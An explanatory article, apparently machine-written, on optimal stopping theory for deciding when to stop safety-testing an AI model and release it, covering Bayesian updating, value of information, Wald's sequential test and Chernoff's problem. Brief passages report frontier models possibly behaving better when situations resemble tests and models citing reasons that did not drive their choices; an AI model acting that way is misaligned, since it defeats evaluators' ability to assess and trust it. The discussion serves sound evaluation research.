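# When to Stop Testing an AI Model and Decide on Release: Optimal Stopping with Costly Delay

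## The choice between another test and a decision

A developer has finished training an AI model, but the safety test results are mixed, and nobody can tell from them whether the model would cause serious harm once released. The developer can release the model, withhold it, or run another test and then face the same three options again. A regulator with the power to block the release has the same choice. Another test may prevent a serious mistake, but it costs money and makes people wait for a model that may be safe.

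Optimal stopping theory is the branch of probability and decision theory that deals with choices of this kind, in which someone spends time or money on each piece of evidence and must choose when to stop and act. A solution is a stopping rule, which determines whether to test again or decide, based on the results so far.

### Beliefs, payoffs and costs

In the simplest version of the problem, the model is either safe or unsafe, where unsafe means that its release would lead to some specified serious harm. Real models differ by degrees, but two states are enough to show the reasoning. The developer does not know which state the model is in, and p is the probability the developer currently gives to its being unsafe. The value of p before a test is the prior, and its value after the developer sees the result is the posterior. The posterior from one test is the prior for the next.

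Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two. It needs two facts about the test: how often an unsafe model sets off an alarm, and how often a safe one does so by mistake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the prior is 30%, that 80% of unsafe models set off the alarm, and that 10% of safe ones do. Of 1,000 such models, 300 are unsafe and 700 safe. The test gives a clean result for 60 of the unsafe models and 630 of the safe ones. After a clean result the developer's model is therefore one of 690, of which 60 are unsafe, and the posterior is 60/690, or about 9%. An alarm puts it among 240 unsafe models and 70 safe ones, and the posterior is 77%. In general, after a clean result,

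p′ = p(1 − u) / [p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

where p′ is the posterior, and u and s are the chances of an alarm from an unsafe and a safe model.

The calculation depends on accurate values of u and s, and u is hard to know for AI models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that frontier models, the most capable of their time, may behave differently when their situation resembles a test, so good behaviour in testing need not carry over to ordinary use. As part of its evidence, it cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models. The institute measured a gap of 24 percentage points in sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. That gap concerns wording rather than testing itself, but it shows how much a measurement can depend on its format. If unsafe models behave well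 under test, u falls. With u at 40% instead of 80%, a clean result leaves 180 unsafe models among 810, and the posterior is 22% instead of 9%.

Whether 9% or 22% is low enough for release depends on the consequences. The payoff table lists them, here in millions of dollars:

| | Model is safe | Model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Release | +100 | −400 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

The expected payoff of release is 100(1 − p) − 400p, where p is the probability that the model is unsafe and 400 is H, the harm expected from releasing an unsafe model. The payoff is positive only when p is below 20%. At the prior of 30% it is −50, so a developer who had to decide today would withhold the model. At 9% it is about +57, and the developer would release. At 22%, the posterior from the weaker test, the developer would still withhold the model despite the clean result.

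Finally, suppose the test takes ten days and costs $100,000 a day in staff and computing. Suppose also that the delay cost, which is the loss from each day the decision is put off, excluding spending on tests, is $400,000. The total cost of the test is then $5 million. Using the same delay cost whether or not the model is safe is a simplification, because holding back an unsafe model forgoes no benefit.

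### What a test is worth

Information has value for a decision only if some possible result would change it. In the example, the developer would withhold the model without a test and get $0. With the test, the developer would release after a clean result. Across the 1,000 imagined models, that means 630 gains of $100 million and 60 losses of $400 million, so the test is worth an average of $39 million per model, or $34 million after subtracting its $5 million cost.

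If the prior is instead 60%, a clean result lowers p to 25%. That is a large change of belief, but p is still above 20%, so the developer withholds whatever the test shows, and the test by itself is worth nothing. It is also worth nothing by itself if the prior is 2%, because even an alarm raises p only to 14% and the developer releases either way.

Health economists use this reasoning to decide which medical research to fund. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the expected value of sample information as the expected benefit of collecting a specific dataset, which corresponds to the 39 above. The expected value of perfect information is the expected benefit of removing all uncertainty. A developer who knew the true state would release the 70% of models that are safe and none of the others, for an average of 70. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic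 Point of Care* explains, for health systems choosing whether to adopt a new technology, that further evidence cannot be worth more than this figure. No testing programme here could therefore justify spending more than $70 million.

The ceiling is highest, at 80, when p is exactly 20% and the developer has no reason to prefer release to withholding. It falls to 40 when p is 10%, and to 30 when p is 70%. A developer who is fairly sure that a model is dangerous gains little from more tests, because they would withhold the model anyway.

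*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) put frontier models in the developer's role, giving them a series of deployment decisions and letting them pay for safety evidence first. The models inspected the evidence much more often when the possible harm was severe, and less often when inspection was expensive. Raising the stated probability of a problem from 10% to 70% had far less effect, changing the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. That is not in itself a mistake, since the ceiling in the example above is also similar at those two probabilities. More worryingly, the models often cited probability as a reason even though it had little effect on what they did. The way the researchers framed the evidence could strongly change close decisions, but the models' explanations mostly didn't mention it.

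### Working backwards from the last test

Suppose the developer has time for two tests of this kind, with independent errors. The developer cannot put a value on the first test without knowing what to do after each result, including whether to run the second. The developer can work this out by backward induction, which means settling the last decision first and then working back to the present.

Once both tests are over, the only options are to release or withhold:

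| Results | p | Better decision | Expected payoff ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean | 2% | Release | +90 |
| One clean, one alarm | 43% | Withhold | 0 |
| Two alarms | 96% | Withhold | 0 |

One step earlier, the developer has seen a single result. If it was clean, releasing at once is worth 57. A second test has an 84% chance of also coming back clean, leading to a release worth 90, and a 16% chance of an alarm, leading to withholding. That averages 75, or 70 after subtracting 5 for the test, so the developer should test again. If the first result was an alarm, the table shows that the developer would withhold whatever the second test found. Testing again would only lose 5 in value, so the developer should withhold immediately.

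The developer can now value the first test. It has a 69% chance of a clean result, which leads to a position worth 70, and a 31% chance of an alarm, which leads to 0. After subtracting the first test's cost of 5, the plan is worth about 43. Withholding today is worth 0 and releasing today is worth −50, so the developer should start testing.

Looking ahead by more than one test can reverse the answer. At the prior of 60%, a single test could not change the decision, but two clean results would lower p to 7%. Testing up to twice, and withholding at the first alarm, is worth about 15 after costs. A developer would miss this option by following the one-step look-ahead rule, which is to test again only if one more test followed by a decision beats deciding now. Under that rule, the developer would withhold at once.

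When there is no limit on the number of tests, there is no last test to start from. The same logic still gives an equation. Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, writes it in terms of losses. With the payoffs used here it becomes

V(p) = max{ 100(1 − p) − 400p, 0, E[V(p′)] − 5 }

V(p) is the value to the developer of holding belief p and choosing optimally from then on. The three terms are the values of releasing, withholding and testing again, and E[V(p′)] is the average value after the next test, taken over its possible results. The continuation region is the set of beliefs at which testing again is worth more than either releasing or withholding. The stopping boundary is the edge of this region, where the developer stops testing and decides whether to release.

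### Stopping rules and fixed budgets

The alternative to a stopping rule is a fixed test budget, in which the developer chooses the number of tests in advance and looks at the results at the end. A fixed budget of two tests leads to the same releases as the plan above, but it is worth about $1.5 million less because the developer also pays for a second test after every initial alarm. The difference is small because only one test can be skipped, and it grows when testers plan hundreds or thousands of runs. Lorden (1980) describes sequential rules as using larger samples when the data are inconclusive and smaller ones when early results are dramatic.

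Fixed budgets are common in AI testing. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes safety benchmarks in which testers give the model each prompt only once or three times. This is inexpensive and covers many kinds of risk, but testers cannot tell from the results how often a model would fail if many people sent it the same prompt. The paper proposes repeating each prompt many more times. Testers still set the number beforehand to balance expense against precision.

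AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, software that adapts as results arrive, ending a series of runs when the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success at a dangerous task may be what the testers are looking for. However, it targets precision rather than the value of a decision. It may therefore waste runs refining a vague estimate when every plausible value already points to withholding the model, or stop at a fairly precise estimate that still straddles the line between release and withholding, when more runs could be very valuable.

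Stopping rules have practical drawbacks. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) found that US defence testers make little use of them, even though they could save money and time. Planners often write the number of test runs into official documents early on. Scoring a result can take longer than the gap before the next test, and people may disagree about what the result shows. Testers who keep checking the data and stop when they like what they see will also get more false findings than their stated error rates imply, unless they correct for the repeated looks.

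### Origins

The theory grew out of weapons testing in the Second World War. In the economist Milton Friedman's account, quoted by Coleman, the US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. The standard method was to fire a fixed number of pairs, say 1,000, and declare one design superior if it won more than 53% of them. Captain Garret Schuyler complained that this was wasteful, since a seasoned ordnance officer could often see the answer after a fraction of the rounds. Wojton and colleagues give a different version, in which Schuyler's question was about anti-aircraft fire against dive bombers.

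Schuyler had taken the complaint to W. Allen Wallis, research director of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Wallis and Friedman worked on it in 1943, decided it might be beyond them, and took it to the mathematician Abraham Wald. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) reprints Wallis's recollection of what followed. Wald was unenthusiastic at first, and phoned the next day to say that such tests might exist but would probably be less powerful than the usual ones. A day later he phoned again to say he had found that they were more powerful and could explain how to construct them.

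The result was the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation, the tester calculates the ratio of the data's likelihoods under two hypotheses, and stops once it is high or low enough to choose between them. On average, this takes considerably fewer observations than a fixed-size test with the same error rates. One forerunner was a 1929 scheme by Harold Dodge and Harry Romig for factory inspection, in which inspectors took a second, larger sample only in borderline cases. American officials thought Wald's version useful enough to keep secret from the enemy for a time. Wald published it in 1945, and his book *Sequential Analysis* came out in 1947.

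In Wald's original procedure, the tester chooses acceptable error rates and needs no prior or payoff table. Later work soon added both. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, assigned costs to wrong actions and to further sampling, and found explicit solutions for two actions when the sampling cost is proportional to the number of observations. Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, proved that optimal Bayesian rules exist under broad conditions and derived recursion formulas for them.

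In 1961 Herman Chernoff, a former student of Wald's, studied a harder case, in which the unknown is a quantity that can take any value, such as how much better or worse one option is than another. The loss from choosing the wrong option grows with the size of that difference. A tester who knows that the difference is close to zero, but not which option is better, may therefore do best to stop, because the loss from a wrong choice would be small.

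## Noisy evidence about a model that is either safe or unsafe

Wald's problem is simpler than Chernoff's because the AI model is either safe or unsafe. Each test result is informative but can be wrong in either direction. The developer may run as many tests as they like, and every test costs the same. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, the optimal rule is to release the model when p is below one value, withhold it when p is above a second, higher value, and test again when p is in between.

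### Why there are two thresholds

The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are the same as in the earlier example: 100 for releasing a safe model, −400 for releasing an unsafe one, and 0 for withholding. Releasing immediately is worth 100 − 500p. As before, V(p) is the value of choosing optimally from belief p onwards.

A textbook chapter, *Applications. Markov Models*, uses a coin toss to work out the shape of V. The chapter is written in terms of losses, but the same argument works for payoffs. Suppose a fair coin is tossed before testing starts. On heads, the model comes from a batch in which 10% are unsafe, and on tails from a batch in which 50% are. A developer who sees the coin can expect the average of V(10%) and V(50%), while one who does not starts from p = 30% and can expect V(30%). Seeing the coin cannot hurt, because the developer can ignore it, so V(30%) is no higher than that average.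 The same holds for any pair of beliefs and any coin, fair or not. V is therefore convex, meaning a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

V is never below the value of immediate release, 100 − 500p, because immediate release is always an option. The two are equal at p = 0, where there is nothing left to learn. The gap between them is convex, so once it becomes positive as p rises, it stays positive. The beliefs at which the developer should release at once therefore form a single interval starting at 0. Because V is 0 at p = 1, the same argument from that end shows that the beliefs at which the developer should withhold form a single interval ending at 1. The continuation region lies between these two intervals. If tests are too expensive, there is no continuation region, and the intervals meet at the break-even point of 20%.

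The thresholds do not depend on how many tests the developer has already run. The developer cannot recover the cost of those tests, and p already reflects their results. (A deadline would change this, because the number of tests remaining would then matter.)

The argument assumes that the developer can assign a single value to p. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) studies a decision maker who considers several priors and guards against the worst of them. Compared with someone who has one prior, this person tends to gather too much evidence when uncertainty is modest and may stop too early when it is high. In the second case, the two-threshold rule no longer holds, and the decision maker partly randomises when to stop.

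### Looking one test ahead

Suppose that 90% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones pass a certain test. Let c be the full cost of running it, delay included. A developer who runs one test, releases the model if it passes and withholds it otherwise can expect

100 × 0.9(1 − p) − 400 × 0.4p − c = 90 − 250p − c

This is better than withholding at once, which is worth 0, when

p < (90 − c)/250

It is better than releasing at once when 90 − 250p − c is more than 100 − 500p, which simplifies to

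p > (10 + c)/250

The one-step look-ahead rule is therefore to test when p is between 8% and 32% if a test costs 10, and between 12% and 28% if it costs 20. At a cost of 40, both formulas give 20%, so the range shrinks to a single point.

These formulas apply only when p is between 4% and 36%, because only then could the result change the decision. Below 4%, the developer would release the model even if it failed, and above 36% they would withhold it even if it passed.

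### Looking further ahead

The one-step rule is right whenever it leads to another test. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter from the same textbook, explains that at least one plan that continues is then better than stopping, so the best plan must continue too. But following the rule can mean stopping too early, as it did at the prior of 60% in the earlier example.

The same happens with the present test at p = 40% and a cost of 10 per test. A single pass lowers p only to 23%, so the one-step rule leads to withholding. But two passes would lower p to 12%, and withholding at the first failure or releasing after two passes is worth 23 on average before testing costs and 6 after.

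Repeating the backward induction until the answer stops changing gives the true continuation region:

| Cost of a test | One-step rule tests when p is | Optimal rule tests when p is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% to 32% | about 7% to 55% |
| 20 | 12% to 28% | 12% to 32% |

Most of the widening is at the upper end. Near the upper threshold, the developer will withhold the model unless good results build up. This happens slowly, because each pass cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by only a little more than half. The benefit of testing comes from a run of passes, which the one-step rule leaves out. Near the lower threshold, the developer will release the model unless the results are bad. One failure multiplies the odds by six, which is often enough to justify withholding the model, so looking one step ahead captures nearly all of the benefit. When a test costs 20, a failure at p = 12% raises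 p to 45%, which is above the upper threshold. The developer would not test again after that failure, so the two rules have the same lower threshold.

Looking two steps ahead is not always enough either. In one of the textbook's examples, a statistician wants to estimate how often a random event occurs, and each observation carries a very small penalty. Under both the one-step and two-step rules, the statistician would make no observations, but would do better to make one and then decide whether to make another 40.

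The same chapter gives a condition under which the one-step rule can be trusted when it calls for stopping. Apart from some technical requirements, the rule must be certain to keep calling for stopping whatever later tests show. In the AI example, this condition holds at every p if a test costs 40 or more, so the developer should decide without testing.

### The sequential probability ratio test

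The two-threshold rule is a form of Wald's sequential probability ratio test. To see why, it helps to use the odds that the model is unsafe, p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if unsafe ÷ chance of the result if safe)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9, or 4/9, and a failure multiplies them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Under Wald's test, the developer keeps a running product of these ratios and stops testing when the product leaves a fixed range.

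When a test costs 10, the thresholds of 7% and 55% correspond to odds of about 0.074 and 1.23. A developer with a prior of 20% starts from odds of 0.25, so it releases the model once the product of the likelihood ratios falls below about 0.30 and withholds it once the product rises above about 4.9. If the model fails the first test, the product is 6 and the developer withholds it. If it passes the first two, the product is 0.20 and the developer releases it. If it passes the first and fails the second, the product is 2.7, p is 40%, and the developer tests again.

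The test has the same form whether its limits come from payoffs and costs, as here, or from chosen error rates, as in Wald's original version. With a prior of 20% and a test cost of 10, a developer following the optimal rule releases about 18% of unsafe models and withholds about 12% of safe ones. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with error rates this low needs fewer tests on average.

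### When evidence arrives continuously

If testing consists of thousands of small automated runs, it is easier to treat the evidence as a continuous flow. Suppose a running score rises at an average rate of μ per day if the model is unsafe and falls at the same rate if it is safe. The score also includes random noise (Brownian motion) with a variance of 1 per day. Testing costs c per day, and the developer can stop at any moment.

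The belief p is then a diffusion, meaning that it moves continuously and at random. It has no average trend, because a developer who expected p to rise tomorrow should already have raised it today. Its variance per day is 4μ²p²(1 − p)², so it moves fastest when p is 50% and hardly at all when the developer is nearly certain. Inside the continuation region, the expected gain from a moment's testing must equal its cost:

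2μ²p²(1 − p)² V″(p) = c

V″ is the curvature of the value function. The more sharply V curves, the more the developer gains from random movements in p. Integrating twice gives

V(p) = (c/2μ²)(2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p)) + A + Bp

where A and B are constants. They and the two thresholds, which can be called p₁ for release and p₂ for withholding, are fixed by four conditions:

V(p₁) = 100 − 500p₁, V′(p₁) = −500, V(p₂) = 0, V′(p₂) = 0

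The conditions on V mean that testing and stopping are worth the same at a threshold. The conditions on its slope, V′, are known as smooth fit and mean that the value function joins the payoff from stopping without a kink. If there were a kink, the developer would do better to keep testing a little longer, so the point could not be a threshold. This is because over a very short time t, the belief moves by an amount proportional to √t, and at a kink the average gain from that movement is also proportional to √t. The cost of waiting is only ct, which is much smaller when t is tiny.

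Ekström and Vaicenavicius (2018) explain in *Bayesian Sequential Testing of the Drift of a Brownian Motion* that an explicit solution is possible because there are only two states. If the trend could take a range of values, the thresholds would also change over time.

### Why high stakes do not require endless testing

The continuous model also shows how testing time depends on the stakes. The algebra is simplest in a symmetric version, in which the two states are equally likely at first and a correct guess about the state earns 1. Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2022), in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, use this version and give an equation for the best place to stop. If G is the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the likelier state at that point, the equation can be written as

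e^G − e^(−G) + 2G = 2μ²/c

When c is small, the first term on the left is much larger than the others, so G is approximately ln(2μ²/c). The log odds move towards the truth at an average rate of 2μ² per unit of time. The expected testing time is therefore roughly

ln(2μ²/c) / 2μ²

The reward for a correct guess is 1, so c is the ratio of cost to stakes. When that ratio is small, testing time grows only with the logarithm of stakes over cost, because each extra hour of testing cuts the remaining chance of a mistake by about the same factor. Each tenfold increase in the stakes therefore adds a fixed amount of testing time.

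Reshidi's team set μ at 0.84 and the cost at 0.2 per minute, which gives an expected testing time of about 39 seconds. The optimal rule would take an average of 2 minutes 50 seconds if the stakes were 10 times as high, 4 minutes 37 seconds if they were 100 times as high, and 6 minutes 17 seconds if they were 1,000 times as high.

This result depends on evidence continuing to arrive at a steady rate. If an unsafe model behaves well in every test, more testing of the same kind does not reduce the chance of a mistake. The calculation is different for tests that can only reveal failures.

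### The effect of a higher delay cost

Suppose a test takes ten days, the developer spends $200,000 a day on it, and delay costs $800,000 a day. The full cost is $10 million. If the delay cost rises to $1.8 million a day, the full cost becomes $20 million, and the continuation region shrinks from 7–55% to 12–32%.

This illustrates the general result that a higher delay cost never enlarges the continuation region. To prove it, suppose testing is worthwhile at some belief under the higher cost. Then some plan that starts with a test is better than deciding now. If the developer follows the same plan under the lower cost, the tests and decisions are the same but each test incurs a lower delay cost, so the plan is worth more. The value of deciding now is unchanged because it involves no further delay. The plan is therefore still better than deciding now, so testing is also worthwhile under the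 lower cost.

The proof works for any kind of test and any number of states. It also works if delay is costly only when the model is safe, since a higher delay cost still cannot make a testing plan more valuable. But it requires the payoffs from release and refusal to stay the same when the delay cost changes.

In this example, the cost of delay is as much a reason to withhold a model as to release it, although people often cite it as a reason to release. If the cost of a test rises from 10 to 20, a developer at p = 10% stops testing and releases the model, while a developer at p = 40% stops testing and withholds it. For any given sequence of results, a developer facing the higher cost decides sooner or at the same time, whether the decision is to release or withhold.

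Earlier decisions are also less accurate overall. When a test costs 20, a developer with a prior of 20% runs one test and acts on the result. They release 40% of unsafe models, compared with about 18% when a test costs 10. But they withhold 10% of safe models instead of 12%, because a safe model has only one chance to fail.

### Do people stop where the rule says?

Economists have tested the two-state model in the laboratory. Reshidi's team asked 34 people to guess, in each of 30 rounds, which of two equally likely states was true. A correct guess earned $2 and waiting cost 40 cents a minute. The screen showed the current probability of each state, so nobody had to apply Bayes' rule. The best strategy was to stop when the probability of either state reached 81%. On average, people stopped at 77%, after 34 seconds instead of the optimal 39.

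In theory, the threshold should stay at 81% however long a round lasts, but people settled for less certainty as time passed. The average does not show this. *Online Appendix for “Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups”* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who decided alone stopped at a probability about 6 percentage points lower in rounds where the evidence was slow to reach 81% than in rounds where it got there quickly. If AI developers behave similarly, they will demand the least certainty when testing has taken longest.

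In another version, 31 people had to choose their waiting time in advance, as with a fixed test budget. They chose 42 seconds on average, when 30 would have been best. They also earned less than people who could stop at any time.

Release decisions often involve several people, so the results for groups of three are also relevant. Members of a group saw the same evidence and received the same payoff, so in theory the voting rule should not have mattered. Groups that decided by majority stopped after 23 seconds on average, at 73%. Groups that needed unanimity took 47 seconds and stopped at 82%, close to the optimum. Reshidi and colleagues suggest that under majority rule people may rush to vote before the other two decide without them. The groups that needed unanimity also had the highest payoffs, even after subtracting the cost of the extra time.

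A second experiment varied the cost of evidence. Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019), in *Learning to hesitate*, had 162 students guess which of two urns a computer had chosen. One urn held six white balls and four black ones, and the other held the reverse. Students could pay to see balls drawn one at a time, with each ball going back into the urn afterwards, and a correct guess earned 20 Australian dollars. Each student played 80 rounds at a single price per ball:

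| Price per ball | Average draws under the optimal rule | Average draws by students |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 19.1 | 9.4 |
| $0.50 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| $1.00 | 1 | 4.2 |

Students bought less evidence when it cost more, as the theory predicts, but they did not adjust nearly enough, buying too little when it was cheap and too much when it was expensive. These mistakes cost them 10% to 25% of their potential earnings. Attitudes to risk did not explain the pattern. The journal version, *Learning to hesitate* (Descamps, Massoni and Page, 2021), shows that random errors in judgement could explain it.

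With practice, students moved closer to the optimal rule when drawing a ball cost $0.50 or $1, but not when it cost $0.10. The $0.10 condition is the most like a release decision in which a mistake would do far more harm than running another test. Students in that condition stopped after about half as many draws as they should have, even though they knew exactly how reliable each draw was, which AI developers don't know about their tests.

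## Evidence about how much good or harm a model does

In Wald's problem, every unsafe model is equally bad. Real releases can do great good, great harm or very little of either, and Chernoff's problem allows for this. The unknown is μ, the net benefit of releasing the model. The developer should release the model if μ is positive and withhold it if μ is negative. The loss from choosing wrongly is proportional to the size of μ.

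As an example, suppose μ is measured in millions of dollars a month. The developer's prior for μ is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 9. Each day of testing gives a result equal to μ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ = 20. (Real tests do not measure benefits in dollars, so this assumes that the developer can translate scores into expected good and harm.) The decision will stand for 25 months, so releasing a harmful model or withholding a beneficial one costs 25|μ|. The multiplier 25 is the loss factor k. A day of testing costs $500,000 including delay, as in the first example, so c is 0.5.

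### Following the estimate

With a normal prior and normal noise, the posterior is also normal, so two numbers describe everything the developer knows. One is y, the current estimate of μ, and the other is s, the variance that remains around it. If the prior has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and the first n results add up to S, then

1/s = 1/σ₀² + n/σ²

y = s(μ₀/σ₀² + S/σ²)

The prior in the example carries as much information as about five days of testing, because (20/9)² is about 5. After n days, s is therefore 400/(n + 5) and y is S/(n + 5).

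The variance s falls on a fixed schedule, whatever the test results. The estimate y moves randomly, with no average trend. The variance of its next move equals the fall in s, because any uncertainty that a test removes becomes variation in the estimate. The standard deviation of the change in y is 3.7 on the first day of testing and 0.2 on the 96th.

If the developer stops, they release the model when y is positive and withhold it when y is negative. The expected loss from a mistake is then

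k√s ψ(|y|/√s), where ψ(u) = φ(u) − u[1 − Φ(u)]

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. Deciding without any tests has an expected loss of about $90 million.

### The heat equation and the free boundary

The number of tests so far is σ²/s − σ²/σ₀², so the money and time already spent also depend only on s. Leaving out a constant, the total cost of stopping at the point (y, s) is

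D(y, s) = cσ²/s + k√s ψ(|y|/√s)

Let B(y, s) be the lowest total cost that the developer can expect from that point. While testing continues, B must equal the average of its values a moment later. If s falls by a tiny amount h, then y moves by a random amount with variance h. This changes B by ½hB_yy on average, where B_yy is the curvature of B in y, while the fall in s changes it by −hB_s, where B_s is the rate at which B rises with s. The two changes must cancel:

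½B_yy = B_s

This is the heat equation, which physicists use to describe how heat spreads along a rod. Here y corresponds to position on the rod and s to time.

The equation holds only inside the continuation region, whose shape is not known in advance, so this is a free-boundary problem. At the boundary, B must equal D and meet it without a kink, as in the two-state problem. The two fixed probabilities that formed the boundary in that problem are replaced by two curves, one for release and one for withholding, because the best place to stop now depends on how much uncertainty is left.

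No formula for the curves is known. Chernoff and Petkau (1984), in *Numerical Methods For Bayes Sequential Decision Problems*, calculated them numerically. Converted to the units of the example, their results are as follows:

| Days of testing | Estimate needed to stop ($ millions a month) | Chance of a wrong decision at that estimate | Total of daily results needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±19 | 2% | ±94 |
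| 5 | ±10 | 5% | ±103 |
| 15 | ±5.0 | 13% | ±101 |
| 45 | ±1.5 | 30% | ±76 |
| 95 | ±0.5 | 41% | ±47 |
| 195 | ±0.1 | 47% | ±25 |

At the start, the developer would decide without testing only if the model's estimated good or harm were at least $19 million a month. After 95 days, they should stop testing if the estimate is $500,000 a month in either direction, even though the decision would have a 41% chance of being wrong.

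### Why the boundary narrows

If the sign of μ is still unclear after a lot of testing, μ is probably small, so a wrong decision would cost little. When the estimate is zero, the average size of μ is about $7 million a month before testing and $1.6 million after 95 days. Later tests are also less likely to change the decision, because each one barely moves the estimate, but each day costs the same as before.

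*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) proved a version of this for a person choosing between two items of unknown value. The total score at which the person should stop eventually shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time spent, whereas in the two-state model it stays constant.

Quick decisions are therefore more often right than slow ones. When a model's effects are large, the evidence is clear early, so the long test campaigns are mostly those in which the two options are nearly equal. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this matches a common pattern in choice experiments, where people who take longer are less likely to pick the option that is usually chosen. The people in the two-state experiment were wrong to settle for less certainty as time passed, but this would have been sensible if they had been unsure how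 large the difference was. Similarly, if AI developers made more mistakes after long evaluations than after short ones, this would not show that they had stopped too early.

### The two-thirds law

A rough argument gives the length of testing when the decision is close. After n tests, the uncertainty about μ is about σ/√n. If the sign is still unclear, μ is probably no larger than that, so about kσ/√n is at stake. Testing for as long again would cost cn. The two are equal when

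cn = kσ/√n, or n = (kσ/c)^(2/3)

In the example, kσ/c is 25 × 20/0.5 = 1,000, so this typical time is 100 days.

A change of units gives the exact version. If the developer measures time in units of (kσ/c)^(2/3), net benefit in units of (cσ²/k)^(1/3), and cost in units of k times the unit of net benefit, then k, σ and c disappear from the equations, so one calculated pair of curves works for every combination of stakes, noise and cost. In the example, the three units are 100 days, $2 million a month and $50 million.

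If the full cost of a day rises eightfold, from $500,000 to $4 million, the unit of time falls to a quarter of its length, because 8^(2/3) is 4. When delay accounts for most of the cost, raising the delay cost alone eightfold has nearly the same effect. According to Chernoff and Petkau's tables, the average length of testing in the example falls from about 15 days to about 4.

That average does not always fall to a quarter, because it also depends on the prior. With a prior three times as wide, testing takes an average of 7.4 days at the lower cost and 2.9 days at the higher one, or 39% as long. As the prior becomes very wide, the ratio of the second average to the first approaches one half. Most values of μ are then so large that a few tests are enough to decide, and the average depends on the rare close calls. Raising the cost eightfold cuts the time spent on each close call to a quarter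 but doubles the range of μ that counts as close.

Higher stakes, by contrast, lengthen testing, and by much more than in the two-state problem, where testing time grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. Here a hundredfold rise in k multiplies the testing time for a close call by about 22. The effect is stronger because the two-state model has a fixed gap between safe and unsafe, while μ can be arbitrarily close to zero. The closer μ is to zero, the longer it takes to find its sign, and higher stakes give a developer reason to resolve these smaller differences.

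### Approximating the boundary

Formulas exist for the two ends of the process. Breakwell and Chernoff (1964), in *Sequential Tests for the Mean of a Normal Distribution II (Large t)*, derived approximations for the case where testing has gone on for a long time. If N is the number of days of testing, counting the prior as five, the leading term puts the boundary at

|y| ≈ kσ²/(4cN²)

Doubling the evidence therefore cuts the estimate needed to stop testing to a quarter of its previous value. In the example, the formula gives 0.50 after 95 days, compared with a true value of 0.47, and is almost exact after 195 days.

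*Sequential Test for the Mean of a Normal Distribution III (Small t)* (Chernoff, 1965) covers the start of testing, when the developer knows very little. With s in the rescaled units, the leading term puts the boundary at √(3 ln s) posterior standard deviations from zero. This approximation is accurate only when the prior is extremely wide. In the example, s starts at 20, and the formula gives 3.0 standard deviations, while the correct figure is 2.1.

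The prior need not be normal. In *Sequential tests for the drift of a Wiener process with a smooth prior*, Simons, Yao and Wu (1987) showed that a change of variables still leads to the heat equation, and worked out the late boundary for any smooth prior that gives some weight to values near zero. The boundary's leading term is the same for all such priors, so developers who start with different views of μ should end up with nearly the same boundary. In the later terms, departures from normality affect the size of the continuation region before they affect its centre.

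These calculations treat evidence as a continuous flow, but a real developer gets results one at a time. Chernoff (1965), in *Sequential Tests for the Mean of a Normal Distribution IV (Discrete Case)*, found that correcting for this moves the total needed to stop towards zero by about 0.58 times the standard deviation of a single result. In the example that is about 12, so after 95 days the developer should stop at a total of ±35 instead of ±47. The total needed is closer to zero because a developer who can stop only at the end of a day has to continue testing for whole days.

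With daily results, the developer in the example should also stop after about 395 days whatever the estimate is, though very few campaigns would last that long. Even if the estimate is exactly zero, one more test reduces the expected loss by only about 0.4kσ/N. This falls below c when N reaches 0.4kσ/c, which is 400 in the example. Later tests are worth still less, so the one-step look-ahead rule is reliable here.

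### Calculating the boundary numerically

To find the whole boundary, Chernoff and Petkau replaced the continuous movement of y with coin flips. Each time s falls by a small amount Δ, y goes up or down by √Δ with equal probability, which gives the right mean and variance. The calculation starts at the end, where so little uncertainty remains that the developer must stop and the cost is D. It then works back towards the beginning of testing, using

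B(y, s) = min{ D(y, s), ½[B(y + √Δ, s − Δ) + B(y − √Δ, s − Δ)] }

The first term is the cost of stopping, and the second is the cost of continuing. The calculation uses the same backward induction as the two-test example, applied to a fine grid.

The coin flips make the region slightly too narrow, by about 0.5√Δ on each side, so the researchers widened it by that amount. They could have used a finer grid instead, but halving the spacing in y takes eight times as much computation. They checked the method on a problem with a known solution, and the boundary was never off by more than 0.4%.

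The continuous problem has no k, σ or c in it, so a single calculation covers every case, even though that calculation cuts the continuous flow into separate steps again. The correction for separate tests then turns the answer into a rule for a particular developer. In *On Chernoff's hypotheses testing problem for the drift of a Brownian motion*, Zhitlukhin and Muravlev later derived an integral equation for the optimal rule and solved it numerically.

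### How much a simpler rule loses

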